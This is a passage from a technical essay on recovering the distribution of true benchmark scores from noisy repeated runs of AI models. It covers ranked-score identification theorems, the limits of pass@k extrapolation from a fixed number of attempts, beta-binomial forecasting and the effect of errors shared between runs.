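Rossberg's two distributions give the same distribution for the difference between two independent errors because their characteristic functions differ only in phase. If ψ(t) is the characteristic function of one error, the difference has characteristic function ψ(t)ψ(−t) = |ψ(t)|², which does not depend on the phase of ψ(t). For both distributions, it equals 1/(1 + t²).

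### Recovering the errors from two ranks

The pair (L, H) contains more information than the spacing, because it also shows where the two scores lie. The economists Susan Athey and Philip Haile conjectured in 2002 that two ranked bids would be enough to recover both distributions. Cho and colleagues proved it two decades later under these assumptions:

- The true score is independent of the run errors, and the errors are independent of each other and share one distribution.
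- The number of runs and the ranks of the two recorded scores are known.
- The errors have a continuous distribution with light tails, meaning that its density falls at least exponentially.
- The errors have a lower limit or an upper limit. Nobody has to know where it is.

The two ranks can be any two, and the theorem places no restriction on the distribution of true scores.

The proof starts by removing the true score in a way that keeps more information than subtraction does. For any two frequencies s and t, the joint characteristic function of the recorded scores is

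E[exp(isL + itH)] = φ(s + t) × E[exp(isa + itb)]

where φ is again the characteristic function of the true scores. The characteristic function of L alone, at frequency s + t, is

E[exp(i(s + t)L)] = φ(s + t) × E[exp(i(s + t)a)]

Dividing the first by the second cancels φ(s + t). The recorded scores therefore determine the ratio

E[exp(isa + itb)] / E[exp(i(s + t)a)]

in which only errors appear. This works near zero frequency, where φ cannot be zero. The light tails then extend the result to all frequencies, because they make the errors' characteristic functions so smooth that their values near zero fix them everywhere else.

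Now suppose that two error distributions, F and G, both fit the data. Let a and b be the ranked errors from n draws of F, and let a′ and b′ be the ranked errors from n separate draws of G. Both distributions must give the same ratio. Multiplying out the denominators leaves a product of characteristic functions on each side, and a product corresponds to a sum of independent quantities. The result is that two pairs of sums must have the same joint distribution:

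(a + a′, b + a′) and (a′ + a, b′ + a)

In each pair, the second entry minus the first is a spacing, b − a or b′ − a′. Cho and colleagues call the second entry a cross-sum because it adds an error from one distribution to an error from the other. F and G must therefore agree on the spacing and the cross-sum jointly, a stronger requirement than agreeing on the spacing alone.

The last step uses the lower limit on the errors, taken here as zero. When the first entry, a + a′, is close to zero, both errors must be close to zero because neither can be negative. The second entries then reduce to b in one pair and b′ in the other. If a is the lowest of three errors and lies at the limit, the other two runs are unrestricted draws, and b is the lower of the two. The lower of two draws from F must then have the same distribution as the lower of two draws from G. Since the distribution of an order statistic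 determines the distribution the draws came from, F and G are the same.

An upper limit is more natural for the best and second best runs, and the theorem also applies in this case if all the signs are reversed. If the best of five errors lies at the upper limit, the second best is the best of the other four, so it is below x with probability F(x)⁴, where F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. Taking the fourth root gives F(x).

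At most one of Rossberg's two distributions can pass this test. When there are two runs and the lower error is zero, the higher error is an ordinary draw from the distribution, which has a ripple in only one of the two cases. Cho and colleagues simulated 100 million pairs of runs and found that the ratios for the two distributions differ clearly at frequencies above about 1.

Once the error distribution is known, ordinary deconvolution gives the distribution of the true scores. Dividing the characteristic function of L by that of a gives φ. One can then shift the errors to average zero and shift the true scores equally in the opposite direction.

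The theorem also extends to runs with different error distributions, but it then requires more data. Suppose that every unit had one run on each of five servers, some noisier than others. The best two scores are still enough if the record also names the server that produced the best score and the errors on all the servers have the same lower limit.

Run errors in percentage scores are bounded, so they meet the conditions on limits and tails. They are not quite continuous, since one attempt at each of 83 problems gives scores in steps of 1.2 points. Averages over many items or attempts are nearly continuous.

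### Estimating the distributions

The proof compares candidate distributions but does not give a formula for estimating them. Conditioning on errors at their limit would also discard nearly all the data. Cho and colleagues instead adapted a simulated sieve estimator, which searches through increasingly flexible distributions for the ones that best reproduce the recorded pairs.

The estimator starts with a rough guess for each distribution, such as a normal curve for the true scores and a normal curve cut off at zero for the errors. It reshapes each guess with a squared polynomial, which can produce many shapes but never a negative density. For each candidate, it simulates as many units as the data contain, drawing a true score and n errors for each unit and keeping only the ranks recorded in the real data. It then chooses the candidate whose simulated pairs have a characteristic function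 closest to that of the real pairs, averaged over a range of frequencies.

In their test, each unit had three runs, and the estimator used only the two lowest scores. They based the true distributions on earlier estimates from eBay car auctions and ran 500 repetitions each with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units. The estimates were reasonably close to both true distributions and improved as the number of units grew. The design somewhat favoured the estimator, because with 4,000 units its polynomials could match the true distributions exactly. Widening the range of frequencies made the estimates more variable.

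A proof shows that the estimates converge to the right distributions when scores are bounded, but not how quickly. No established method puts a confidence band around them. Cho and colleagues left inference for future work and noted that similar problems, such as the one Kato, Sasaki and Ura built confidence bands for, need special methods. Cho and colleagues' code is public, and the journal that published their article checked that it reproduces the results. A few dozen checkpoints would be a far smaller sample than those in the test.

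### What very large gaps reveal

Luo removed the need for a limit on the errors by looking at units whose recorded scores are unusually far apart. To illustrate with a simpler case, suppose there are two runs and the errors always lie between −5 and +5. A gap of nearly 10 points is possible only if one error is close to −5 and the other is close to +5. Subtracting 5 from the higher score then gives the true score almost exactly. Because the errors are independent of the true scores, units with large gaps have the same distribution of true scores as all the others.

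Without limits, a large gap can still pin down the errors if very large errors are rare enough. Luo's example has two runs and an error density proportional to exp(−x⁴/4), which falls much faster than a normal density. Suppose that the gap is d. If the higher error is y, the lower one is y − d, and the density of y is proportional to

exp(−[(y − d)⁴ + y⁴]/4)

The most likely value is y = d/2, with the lower error at −d/2. To see how closely y stays to that value, write y = d/2 + z. The sum in the brackets becomes 2z⁴ + 3d²z² + d⁴/8. The last term does not involve z, so the density of z is proportional to

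exp(−3d²z²/4 − z⁴/2)

As d grows, the first term dominates and z becomes approximately normal with variance 2/(3d²), which shrinks towards zero. The higher score minus d/2 therefore approaches the true score.

In this example, a single error has a standard deviation of 0.82. Among units with a gap of 3, the standard deviation of z is 0.27, about a third as large, but only about four units in a thousand have a gap of at least 3. Among units with a gap of 4, it is 0.20, but only about six units in a million have a gap of at least 4. Luo uses large gaps to prove identification and suggests that estimation should use the whole joint distribution of the recorded scores. The paper does not develop an estimator or confidence intervals.

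The general theorem covers any two ranks from any known number of runs. It requires the error density to have tails "thinner than Gaussian", meaning that the curvature of its negative logarithm grows without limit in both tails. A density with tails like exp(−|x|³) qualifies, whatever its shape in the middle. The errors then concentrate around a location that depends on the gap. This location need not be d/2, and it is not known in advance because it depends on the unknown error distribution. But if two error distributions both fit the data, their locations can differ only by a constant as the gap grows. The data therefore determine the distribution of true scores up to a shift, and requiring the errors to average zero fixes that shift.

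Normal errors just fail the condition. With standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of their density is x²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its curvature is 1/σ² everywhere. Repeating the calculation for two runs gives

[(y − d)² + y²]/(2σ²) = z²/σ² + d²/(4σ²)

so z has variance σ²/2 however large the gap is. The reason is simple: the higher score minus half the gap is the average of the two runs, and with normal errors the gap gives no information about the error in the average. For σ = 3, a blur with a standard deviation of 2.1 points remains. A similar calculation for the best and second best of five runs leaves a variance of about σ²/5.

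Ranking the scores does no harm when there are only two runs, because both scores are recorded and Kotlarski's lemma applies once they are shuffled. But neither theorem on ranked scores covers the best two of five runs with exactly normal errors, because these errors are unbounded and their tails are slightly too thick. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible.

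Real benchmark errors are limited in size, even when a normal curve describes them well, so the theorem of Cho and colleagues formally applies to them, but it may not help much in practice. On a benchmark scored out of 100, if the strongest unit has a true score of 90 and errors are independent of true scores, no unit can have an error above 10 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, hardly any run would come near that limit, so an analyst with a realistic amount of data would probably have to assume something about the shape of the error distribution.

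### An example with normal errors

Suppose a developer ran several hundred checkpoints five times each and published the best and second-best scores of each. The best scores average 72.0 and the second-best average 71.0. Assume the errors are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every checkpoint.

The best of five normal errors averages 1.163σ and the second best averages 0.495σ, so the average gap between them should be 0.668σ. The recorded gap averages 1.0 points, so σ is 1.0/0.668, or about 1.50. The best scores are therefore too high by 1.163 × 1.50 = 1.74 points on average, which puts the mean true score at about 70.3.

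The spread of the best scores also needs correcting, because it includes variance from the errors. The best of five normal errors has a variance of 0.448σ², or about 1.0 here, so if the best scores have a variance of 10.0 across checkpoints, the true scores have a variance of about 9.0. The best and second-best errors have a covariance of 0.224σ², or 0.5, so the two recorded scores should have a covariance of about 9.5. A value far from that would cast doubt on the assumptions. Dividing the characteristic function of the best scores by that of the best of five normal errors gives the characteristic function of the true scores, which determines their whole distribution.

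The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and the number of runs. The table shows how many points to subtract from the average best score when the average gap to the second-best score is 1.0.

| Shape of the run errors | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with a long upper tail | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Uniform | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
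| Exponential, with a long lower tail | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 |

The correction is largest when errors have a long lower tail, because the best runs then bunch together near the top, and a one-point gap between them implies that most runs are much worse. Agents might well have such errors if a run occasionally goes badly wrong. The agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' data that averaged 31.4% over ten runs had a lowest score 2.6 points below that average and a highest score only 1.0 point above it. Ten runs of one agent are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that errors are normally distributed.

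Misreporting the number of runs can distort the estimate as much as assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution. With normal errors and the same gap of 1.0, the correction to the best score is 1.0 points for three runs and 2.9 for ten. If the developer in the example actually ran each checkpoint ten times but reported the scores as the best two of five, the mean true score would be about 69.1 instead of 70.3. A developer can easily make this mistake without being dishonest, for example by leaving out runs that crashed or forgetting early runs from before the final write-up.

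The published scores would be of little use for estimating the number of runs. With normal errors and an average gap of 1.0, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.80 for three runs, 0.83 for five and 0.87 for ten. Distinguishing five runs from ten this way would probably take thousands of checkpoints, even if the errors were known to be exactly normal. The number of runs has to come from the developer's logs, which should list every run that could have supplied the reported score.

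## When scores are built from pass-or-fail answers

The methods for complete records and for ranked scores both require each run's error to be independent of the true score. Most benchmark scores are counts of passes, and the error in a count depends on the probability of passing. This dependence is often mild enough to ignore or correct in whole-benchmark scores, but it is severe for single items, where two attempts per item are no longer enough to recover the distribution of pass probabilities.

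### How the errors depend on the true score

An item with success probability p has an error of 1 − p after a pass and −p after a failure. If p = 0.9, the error is either +0.1 or −0.9. If p = 0.3, it is either +0.7 or −0.3. The errors still average zero, but they are not independent of p, because a single error is enough to calculate p exactly.

Kotlarski's formula gives impossible answers on pass-or-fail data. For items whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with two attempts at each, it gets the mean and variance right, because these only require errors that average zero and are independent between attempts. But the distribution it implies has 79% of items at a success probability of 1/3, 26% at 4/3 and minus 9% at 7/3, followed by an infinite series of smaller terms.

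Adding up many items helps, but the run error still depends on the true score. With 100 equally hard items and a true score of p, the standard deviation of the run error is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 5 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. The errors are symmetric at 50%, but at 95% a run can be 10 points too low and never more than 5 points too high. The scores also move in steps of one point.

Real items vary in difficulty, which makes run errors smaller than they would be if all items were equally hard. The variance of the run error is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, divided by the number of items, where p is the model's chance of solving an item. Two models with the same true score can therefore have very different run errors. For example, a model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest has a true score of 50% and no run error. For the Qwen model on the 83 AMC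 problems, the success rates imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 points for a run with one attempt per problem, compared with 5.2 points if every problem were equally hard.

How much this matters depends on the range of true scores. For checkpoints between 60% and 75% on 100 equally hard items, the standard deviation of the error only falls from 4.9 to 4.3 points, so the additive model is a reasonable approximation. It is a poor approximation for a leaderboard that runs from 20% to 98%, where the jackknife correction is safer because it lets the error variance change with the true score.

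### What rescaling can repair

Statisticians have long handled errors of this kind by replacing the share of correct answers, x, with arcsin √x. For n equally hard items, the standard deviation of the error on the new scale is close to 1/(2√n). With 100 items, that is about 0.05 at true scores of both 50% and 95%. One could apply Kotlarski's formula to the rescaled scores and convert the result back into percentages. The more familiar log-odds scale, log(x/(1 − x)), is worse for this purpose because its errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 at 50% and 0.46 at 95%, and a perfect score becomes infinite.

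The arcsine scale evens out the spread of the errors, but the scores still move in steps and have a ceiling. The average of the rescaled scores also differs slightly from the rescaled true score, by about a tenth of a standard deviation at 95%. If items differ in difficulty, the spread is not constant even on the new scale. Rescaling the scores for a single item achieves nothing, because it only replaces two possible values with two others.

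### What a fixed number of attempts can identify

The alternative is to model the passes directly. Suppose the model makes R independent attempts at every item. An item with success probability p gives c passes with probability

(R choose c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)^(R − c)

where (R choose c) is the number of ways to pick c attempts out of R. The recorded counts are a mixture of such binomial distributions, one for each value of p. This binomial mixture model doesn't need additive errors, and it specifies the noise completely once p is known.

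Even so, the counts identify only the first R moments of the distribution of p, however many items there are. These moments are the averages over items of p, p² and so on up to p^R. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit this result to the statistician Henry Teicher, who published it in 1963. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove it for language-model benchmarks and work out its consequences.

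The proof first shows that the moments determine the counts. Multiplying out pᶜ(1 − p)^(R − c) gives a polynomial in p with no power above R, so its average over items depends only on the first R moments. With two attempts, for example, the shares of items with each result are

two passes: E[p²]
one pass: 2E[p] − 2E[p²]
no passes: 1 − 2E[p] + E[p²]

where E stands for the average over items. Two distributions with the same E[p] and E[p²] therefore produce the same data.

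Conversely, the counts determine the first R moments. If we pick j of an item's R attempts at random, all j pass with probability pʲ. For an item with c recorded passes, the share of such picks in which every attempt passed is (c choose j)/(R choose j), and averaging this share over items gives E[pʲ]. This method does not work for j above R because each item has only R attempts.

It remains to show that different distributions can share their first R moments. For R = 2, one family of examples has the density

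1 + a(20p³ − 30p² + 12p − 1)

for any a between −1 and 1. The expression in brackets averages zero over the interval from 0 to 1, and still does after multiplication by p or p². Every member of the family therefore has the same first two moments as the uniform distribution, which is the case a = 0. Singh and Singh use the same construction, based on Legendre polynomials, for every R.

In exceptional cases, the first R moments leave only one possible distribution. If no item ever has both a pass and a failure, then E[p] = E[p²], so every success probability must be 0 or 1. In most cases, though, more items only make the estimates of the first R moments more precise, and learning about further moments takes more attempts per item. As *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes, a distribution between 0 and 1 is fully determined by all its moments, so the ambiguity would disappear with unlimited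 attempts.

### An example with two attempts, and pass@k

The unidentified moments affect a quantity that many developers report. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over items. It is also the average best score in k attempts, since the best of several zeros and ones is 1 if any of them is 1. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

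and multiplying out the power gives a combination of the first k moments. R attempts per item therefore identify pass@1 to pass@R but in general not pass@(R + 1).

Suppose a model attempts each of a very large number of items twice, and passes both attempts on a third of the items, one on a third and neither on a third. Then E[p] = 1/2 and E[p²] = 1/3. All four distributions in the table fit these data perfectly.

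| Success probabilities | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Half the items at 0.211, half at 0.789 | 0.667 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| A quarter at 0, the rest at 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| A quarter at 1, the rest at 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the extremes according to Singh and Singh's method for computing bounds. No distribution that fits the data has a pass@10 below 0.750 or above 0.987. Two attempts per item are not enough to tell whether a quarter of the benchmark is impossible for the model or the model would eventually solve every item.

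A third attempt at each item would rule out the last two rows but would not separate the first two, which also have the same third moment. With four attempts, 20% of items would have exactly two passes in the first row and 16.7% in the second, a difference detectable with several hundred items.

The same ambiguity affects majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and gives its most common answer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives bounds on voting accuracy from two recorded answers per question. If a vote is correct whenever most of the answers are, the accuracy of a three-answer vote in the example could be anywhere from 0.444 to 0.556. Single answers are right half the time, so voting could raise or lower accuracy.

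When k is at most R, there is an unbiased estimator of pass@k that assumes nothing about the distribution. For an item with c passes in R attempts, it is

1 − (R − c choose k)/(R choose k)

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one pass. An item with three passes in ten attempts gets 1 − 21/252, or 0.917, for k = 5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give 0.832. The second method's estimates are too low on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p and random errors in the estimate of p raise its average.

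### How far the data restrict an extrapolation

The recorded counts limit the possible values of pass@k even when k is greater than R, without further assumptions. Singh and Singh measured how wide these limits are on a public dataset that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 10,000 attempts at each problem by two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones, calculated the results expected from unlimited similar items with 16 or 64 attempts each, and computed the range of pass@k values compatible with those results. The table gives the share of items still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. MATH consists of competition problems, GSM8K of school word problems and CodeContests of programming tasks.

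| Benchmark and model | Reference value | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The problem items have success probabilities between about 1/k and 1/R. If an item has p = 0.001, a model will fail all R = 16 attempts 98% of the time, so the item looks impossible, but at least one of k = 1,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

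The narrow ranges in the last column are less useful than they look, because calculating them requires the exact share of problems with each number of passes. For 64 attempts, the calculation failed at 16 digits of precision and needed between 50 and 120. With 128 problems, sampling error alone can move these shares by several percentage points.

Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that is valid for small samples. It uses only the share of items that fail all R attempts, because the share that would still be unsolved after more attempts can't be larger. In simulations of 16 attempts at 128 problems, designed to resemble the smaller model's results on MATH, the typical 95% interval for the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts ran from almost zero to 42%.

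### Estimating the whole distribution

The psychologist Frederic Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s, with people in place of items. Each person had an unknown probability of answering a question correctly, and Lord wanted to estimate the distribution of these probabilities over the population from a short test. His version also fits a leaderboard, where models replace people and the benchmark's items replace the test questions. One run on 100 items then identifies 100 moments of the distribution over models, provided that all the items are equally hard for any given model. If they aren't, the binomial formula overstates the run error.

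A natural estimator is nonparametric maximum likelihood, which chooses, from all distributions between 0 and 1, one under which the recorded counts are most probable. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) analyzed its accuracy in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every item has p = 0.5, an estimate that puts them all at 0.45 is off by 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5.

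The table shows how the error shrinks with R attempts at each of N items, ignoring constant factors. "Few attempts" means R is at most a constant multiple of log N, and "more attempts" means a range above that where R is still much smaller than N.

| Estimator | Few attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rates | 1/√R + 1/√N | 1/√R + 1/√N |
| Matching the first R moments | 1/R | fails |
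| Maximum likelihood | 1/R | 1/√(R log N) |

With many items and few attempts, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the error of the observed success rates and cuts the error of the maximum likelihood estimate to about a quarter. Moment matching fails when R is large because the higher moments are too noisy to estimate.

No estimator can improve on these maximum-likelihood rates by more than a constant factor. For any method, the expected error exceeds 1/(4R) on some distribution, even with unlimited items. That is 0.125 for two attempts and 0.025 for ten. The limit exists because different distributions can give identical data. The last two distributions in the earlier example's table do this and are 0.333 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.167 away from one of them.

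For the same reason, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not be unique. Vinayak and colleagues point out that the best-fitting set of count probabilities is unique, but many distributions can produce it. Software usually returns only one of these distributions, and its peaks and gaps may be arbitrary.

A mild assumption about the distribution's shape can help. Ye and Bickel studied distributions that are high at both ends and low in the middle, as the Qwen model's success rates on the AMC problems seem to be. If the number of attempts per item, R, grows at least as fast as N^(2/3), where N is the number of items, their estimator's error shrinks like N^(−1/3). For 1,000 items, N^(2/3) is 100, so this approach suits evaluations with many attempts per item.

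### The hardest items and power laws

When k is large, pass@k depends almost entirely on the items with the lowest success probabilities. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain an earlier finding that −log(pass@k), which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small, often falls like a power of k. The finding was puzzling because the chance of failing any single item k times, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially, which is much faster. For an item with p = 0.01, the chance of failing every attempt is 37% after 100 attempts and only 0.004% after 1,000.

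Averaging over items can turn these exponential curves into a power law. Suppose that near zero the density of success probabilities is approximately cp^(b − 1), for some positive c and b. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. For large k, only items with small p are likely to remain unsolved, and for them (1 − p)ᵏ is close to exp(−kp). Writing z for kp, the unsolved share becomes

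∫ exp(−z) × c(z/k)^(b − 1) dz/k = cΓ(b)k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is the gamma function, a constant for given b. If b is 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of about 3.2. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies this kind of lower tail.

They checked the explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems and on several commercial and open models given 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, where "success" means an attack got past the model's safeguards. On each problem or request, −log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The distributions of single-attempt success rates mostly had the predicted lower tail. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose safeguards failed on every request within the allowed number of attempts. Its distribution lacked that tail, and its overall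 curve fell faster than a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues then used the fitted distribution to predict the exponent b. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about one-tenth the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the pass@k curve. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both use all the attempts.

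This evidence supports a power law over the range of k that the attempts cover. It gives weaker support for extending the law beyond that range, because a fixed number of attempts does not identify the exponent. Singh and Singh construct two smooth densities that give identical counts but have exponents of 1 and 2. With 10,000 attempts per problem, we can see the tail down to success probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, but we have to assume its shape below that.

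Meir and colleagues point out that if the exponent b is below 1, which they describe as the common case, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen item is infinite. A program that keeps trying each item until it succeeds will eventually get stuck, so they recommend moving to another item after every failure.

### Beta-binomial forecasts

One way to predict pass@k beyond R is to assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fitted the two parameters to the numbers of passes and attempts by maximum likelihood, then computed pass@k from the fitted distribution.

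They argue that the most common earlier method, fitting a line to the pass@k curve, treats the points as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same attempts and differ in precision. The line can also predict pass rates above 1. In their view, Schaeffer and colleagues' method, which sorts observed success rates into bins, puts too much weight on very hard items. In one simulation with 64 problems, 256 attempts in total and a target of pass@1000, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. The simulation favored the beta-binomial fit because the true success probabilities followed a uniform distribution, which belongs to the beta family.

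The tests on real data are more informative. Kazdan and colleagues used 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the reference and gave each method a small subset, typically averaging 1 to 100 attempts per problem. For k up to 1,000, the beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the reference for nearly all models and budgets. Kazdan and colleagues also directed more attempts to the problems with the fewest passes so far, which the likelihood allows but the line-fitting method does not. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) found that a beta-binomial adjustment brought predictions on MATH questions closer to the observed pass@k, though only for up to ten attempts.

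The accuracy of the forecasts still depends on the assumed curve. In the two-attempt example, a beta-binomial fit would always return the uniform distribution and predict a pass@10 of 0.909, whichever row of the table was true. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

Singh and Singh found such differences when they fitted beta-binomials to the expected share of items at each pass count in 64 attempts. The fit for the smaller Llama forecast that 8.7% of MATH items would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, against an estimated 6.6%. For the larger Llama, the forecast was 4.3% against 3.0%. On GSM8K, it was 0.001% against 0.21%, about 200 times too low. One GSM8K problem had 13 passes in 10,000 attempts while every other problem had a success rate above 20%, and a smooth two-parameter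 curve cannot fit a single isolated item. The GSM8K error is only 0.2 percentage points of pass@1000, so it would hardly change a test based on average squared error. It would matter a great deal if the attempts were attacks and the aim was to measure how often a safeguard holds.

Mixing several beta distributions makes the curve more flexible. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four distributions to 104 model-benchmark combinations with 80 attempts per item. They used five attempts to predict performance over 60, averaging the errors for two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts pass, and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60. On a science benchmark with 3,600 questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for treating each item's observed success rate as its true one. On two collections of competition mathematics benchmarks,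 with 30 to 53 problems per benchmark, the errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8.

When k was no larger than the number of attempts already made, the unbiased estimators were more accurate than the mixtures in every comparison. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the mixtures only for larger k and for confidence intervals. With 30 problems and five attempts, those intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

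Tironi and colleagues also estimated how a model's score varies with the wording of the prompt. They treated prompts as the units and questions as the attempts, much as Lord did with people and test questions. From 300 recorded answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, their estimated distribution of scores was off by 3.7 points on average, against 8.5 for a comparable method. Their statistical model doesn't account for some questions being hard under every prompt, which they list as a limitation.

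### Using a third run instead of the additive model

Whole-benchmark scores take many values, so a more general theorem can help with them. Hu and Schennach (2008) proved that three measurements of each unit can replace the additive model. The spread and shape of the errors may then change with the true score in ways that nobody has to specify. For three runs, the main conditions are:

- Once the true score is known, the three runs are independent of each other. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) describes a version of this condition and similar ones in related work.
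- Different distributions of true scores always lead to different distributions of recorded scores.
- Units with different true scores have different distributions of run scores.
- Some known feature of a unit's run scores, such as their mean, equals its true score.

The definition of the true score as a long-run average guarantees the last two. The theorem also needs some technical conditions on the densities.

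Suppose we record only whether each run of a checkpoint beat 70%, and the checkpoints fall into two groups. The weaker group, which contains 80% of the checkpoints, beats 70% in 10% of its runs, and the stronger group does so in 80% of its runs. Then 24% of single runs beat 70%. If we run each checkpoint more than once, both runs beat 70% in 13.6% of pairs, and all three do in 10.32% of triples. These three percentages are just enough to solve for the three unknowns, which are the two success rates and the size of one group. Without a third run, we would have only the first two percentages.

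The general proof groups units by their score on the third run. High true scores are more common in the groups with high third scores, but units with the same true score have the same distribution of first and second scores in every group. Comparing the first two runs across groups therefore separates the distribution of true scores from that of the errors. The comparison is made by finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix, or of its continuous equivalent.

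The theorem doesn't remove the moment limit for single items. One attempt has only two possible results, so it can distinguish at most two levels of success probability, and the theorem's second condition fails if there are more. A score on 100 items has 101 possible values, so strictly speaking it also fails the condition when true scores are continuous, but only fine detail is lost.

The first condition is hard to meet because models with the same true score can differ in how much their scores vary between runs. Of two models with a true score of 50%, one might solve the same half of the items every time while the other has an even chance on each item. If a run scores far from 50%, it probably came from the second model, so the next run is likely to be far from 50% as well. The runs are then dependent even though the true score is known and every attempt was independent. This problem should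 be smaller for checkpoints from one training recipe than for models from different companies, because the same items are probably hard for all the checkpoints.

If the errors are small, two runs may be enough to learn approximately how the error variance changes with the true value. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables* (2024) shows how to do this using a second measurement, with an approximation that improves as the errors shrink.

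## What dependence between runs does to the recovered distribution

All of these methods, including the binomial model and the three-run theorem, assume that the errors in different runs of a unit are independent once the true score is known. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they measure a patient twice. Vach and Gerke (2021), in *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure*, call repeated measurements "perfect replicates" if their errors are uncorrelated, and warn that replicates are often imperfect. In their example, scans are used to measure tumour size. Inflammation around a tumour looks like active tumour, so every scan of that patient overstates the size, whoever reads it, and comparing the scans would not reveal the error.

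The same error can widen the recovered distribution, shift it or leave it unchanged, depending on which runs and units share it. The examples below use made-up variances and assume that the spread of the errors does not depend on the true score.

### An error common to all runs of a unit

Suppose a developer wants to know how checkpoints perform across a fleet of servers, some of which time out more often than others. To save effort, the developer runs each checkpoint on one randomly chosen server. All runs of a checkpoint then contain the same error C, as well as a separate error for each run:

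X₁ = T + C + ε₁
X₂ = T + C + ε₂

Suppose the true scores T have a variance of 9, the shared error C a variance of 4 and the separate errors a variance of 4, all independent. Single runs then have a variance of 17, and two runs of the same checkpoint have a covariance of 13 because they share both T and C. An analyst who takes this covariance for the variance of the true scores will estimate their standard deviation as √13, or about 3.6 points, when it is really 3.0.

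The rest of the recovered distribution also belongs to T + C instead of T. The derivation of Kotlarski's formula requires the common part of the two scores to be independent of ε₁ and ε₂, and T + C meets that condition just as T does. The formula therefore gives φ(t)χ(t), the characteristic function of T + C, where χ is the characteristic function of C. The recorded pairs can't reveal this error, because the same pairs would arise if C were always zero and the true scores had a variance of 13.

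If the true scores and C are normal and the mean is 60, 2.3% of checkpoints have true scores above 66, but 4.8% of the recovered distribution lies above 66. The shape of the distribution can change too. Suppose half of the servers add two points and half subtract two, which also gives C a variance of 4. The recovered distribution is then an average of two copies of the true distribution, four points apart. If the true scores were normal with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the recovered curve would have two peaks, and a reader might conclude that the training recipe produces two kinds of checkpoint.

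More runs on the same server don't help. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, which for a single run is 9/17, or 0.53. Analysts usually estimate it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between units rather than between runs of one unit. Here the intraclass correlation is 13/17, or 0.76, so it overestimates the reliability. The table shows what happens to both when the developer averages more runs on the same server.

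| Runs averaged per checkpoint | Apparent reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Actual reliability cannot exceed 9/13, or 0.69, because averaging removes only the errors that are separate to each run. With 100 runs, each average appears accurate to about 0.2 points, judging by the variation between runs, but the typical error is still about 2 points.

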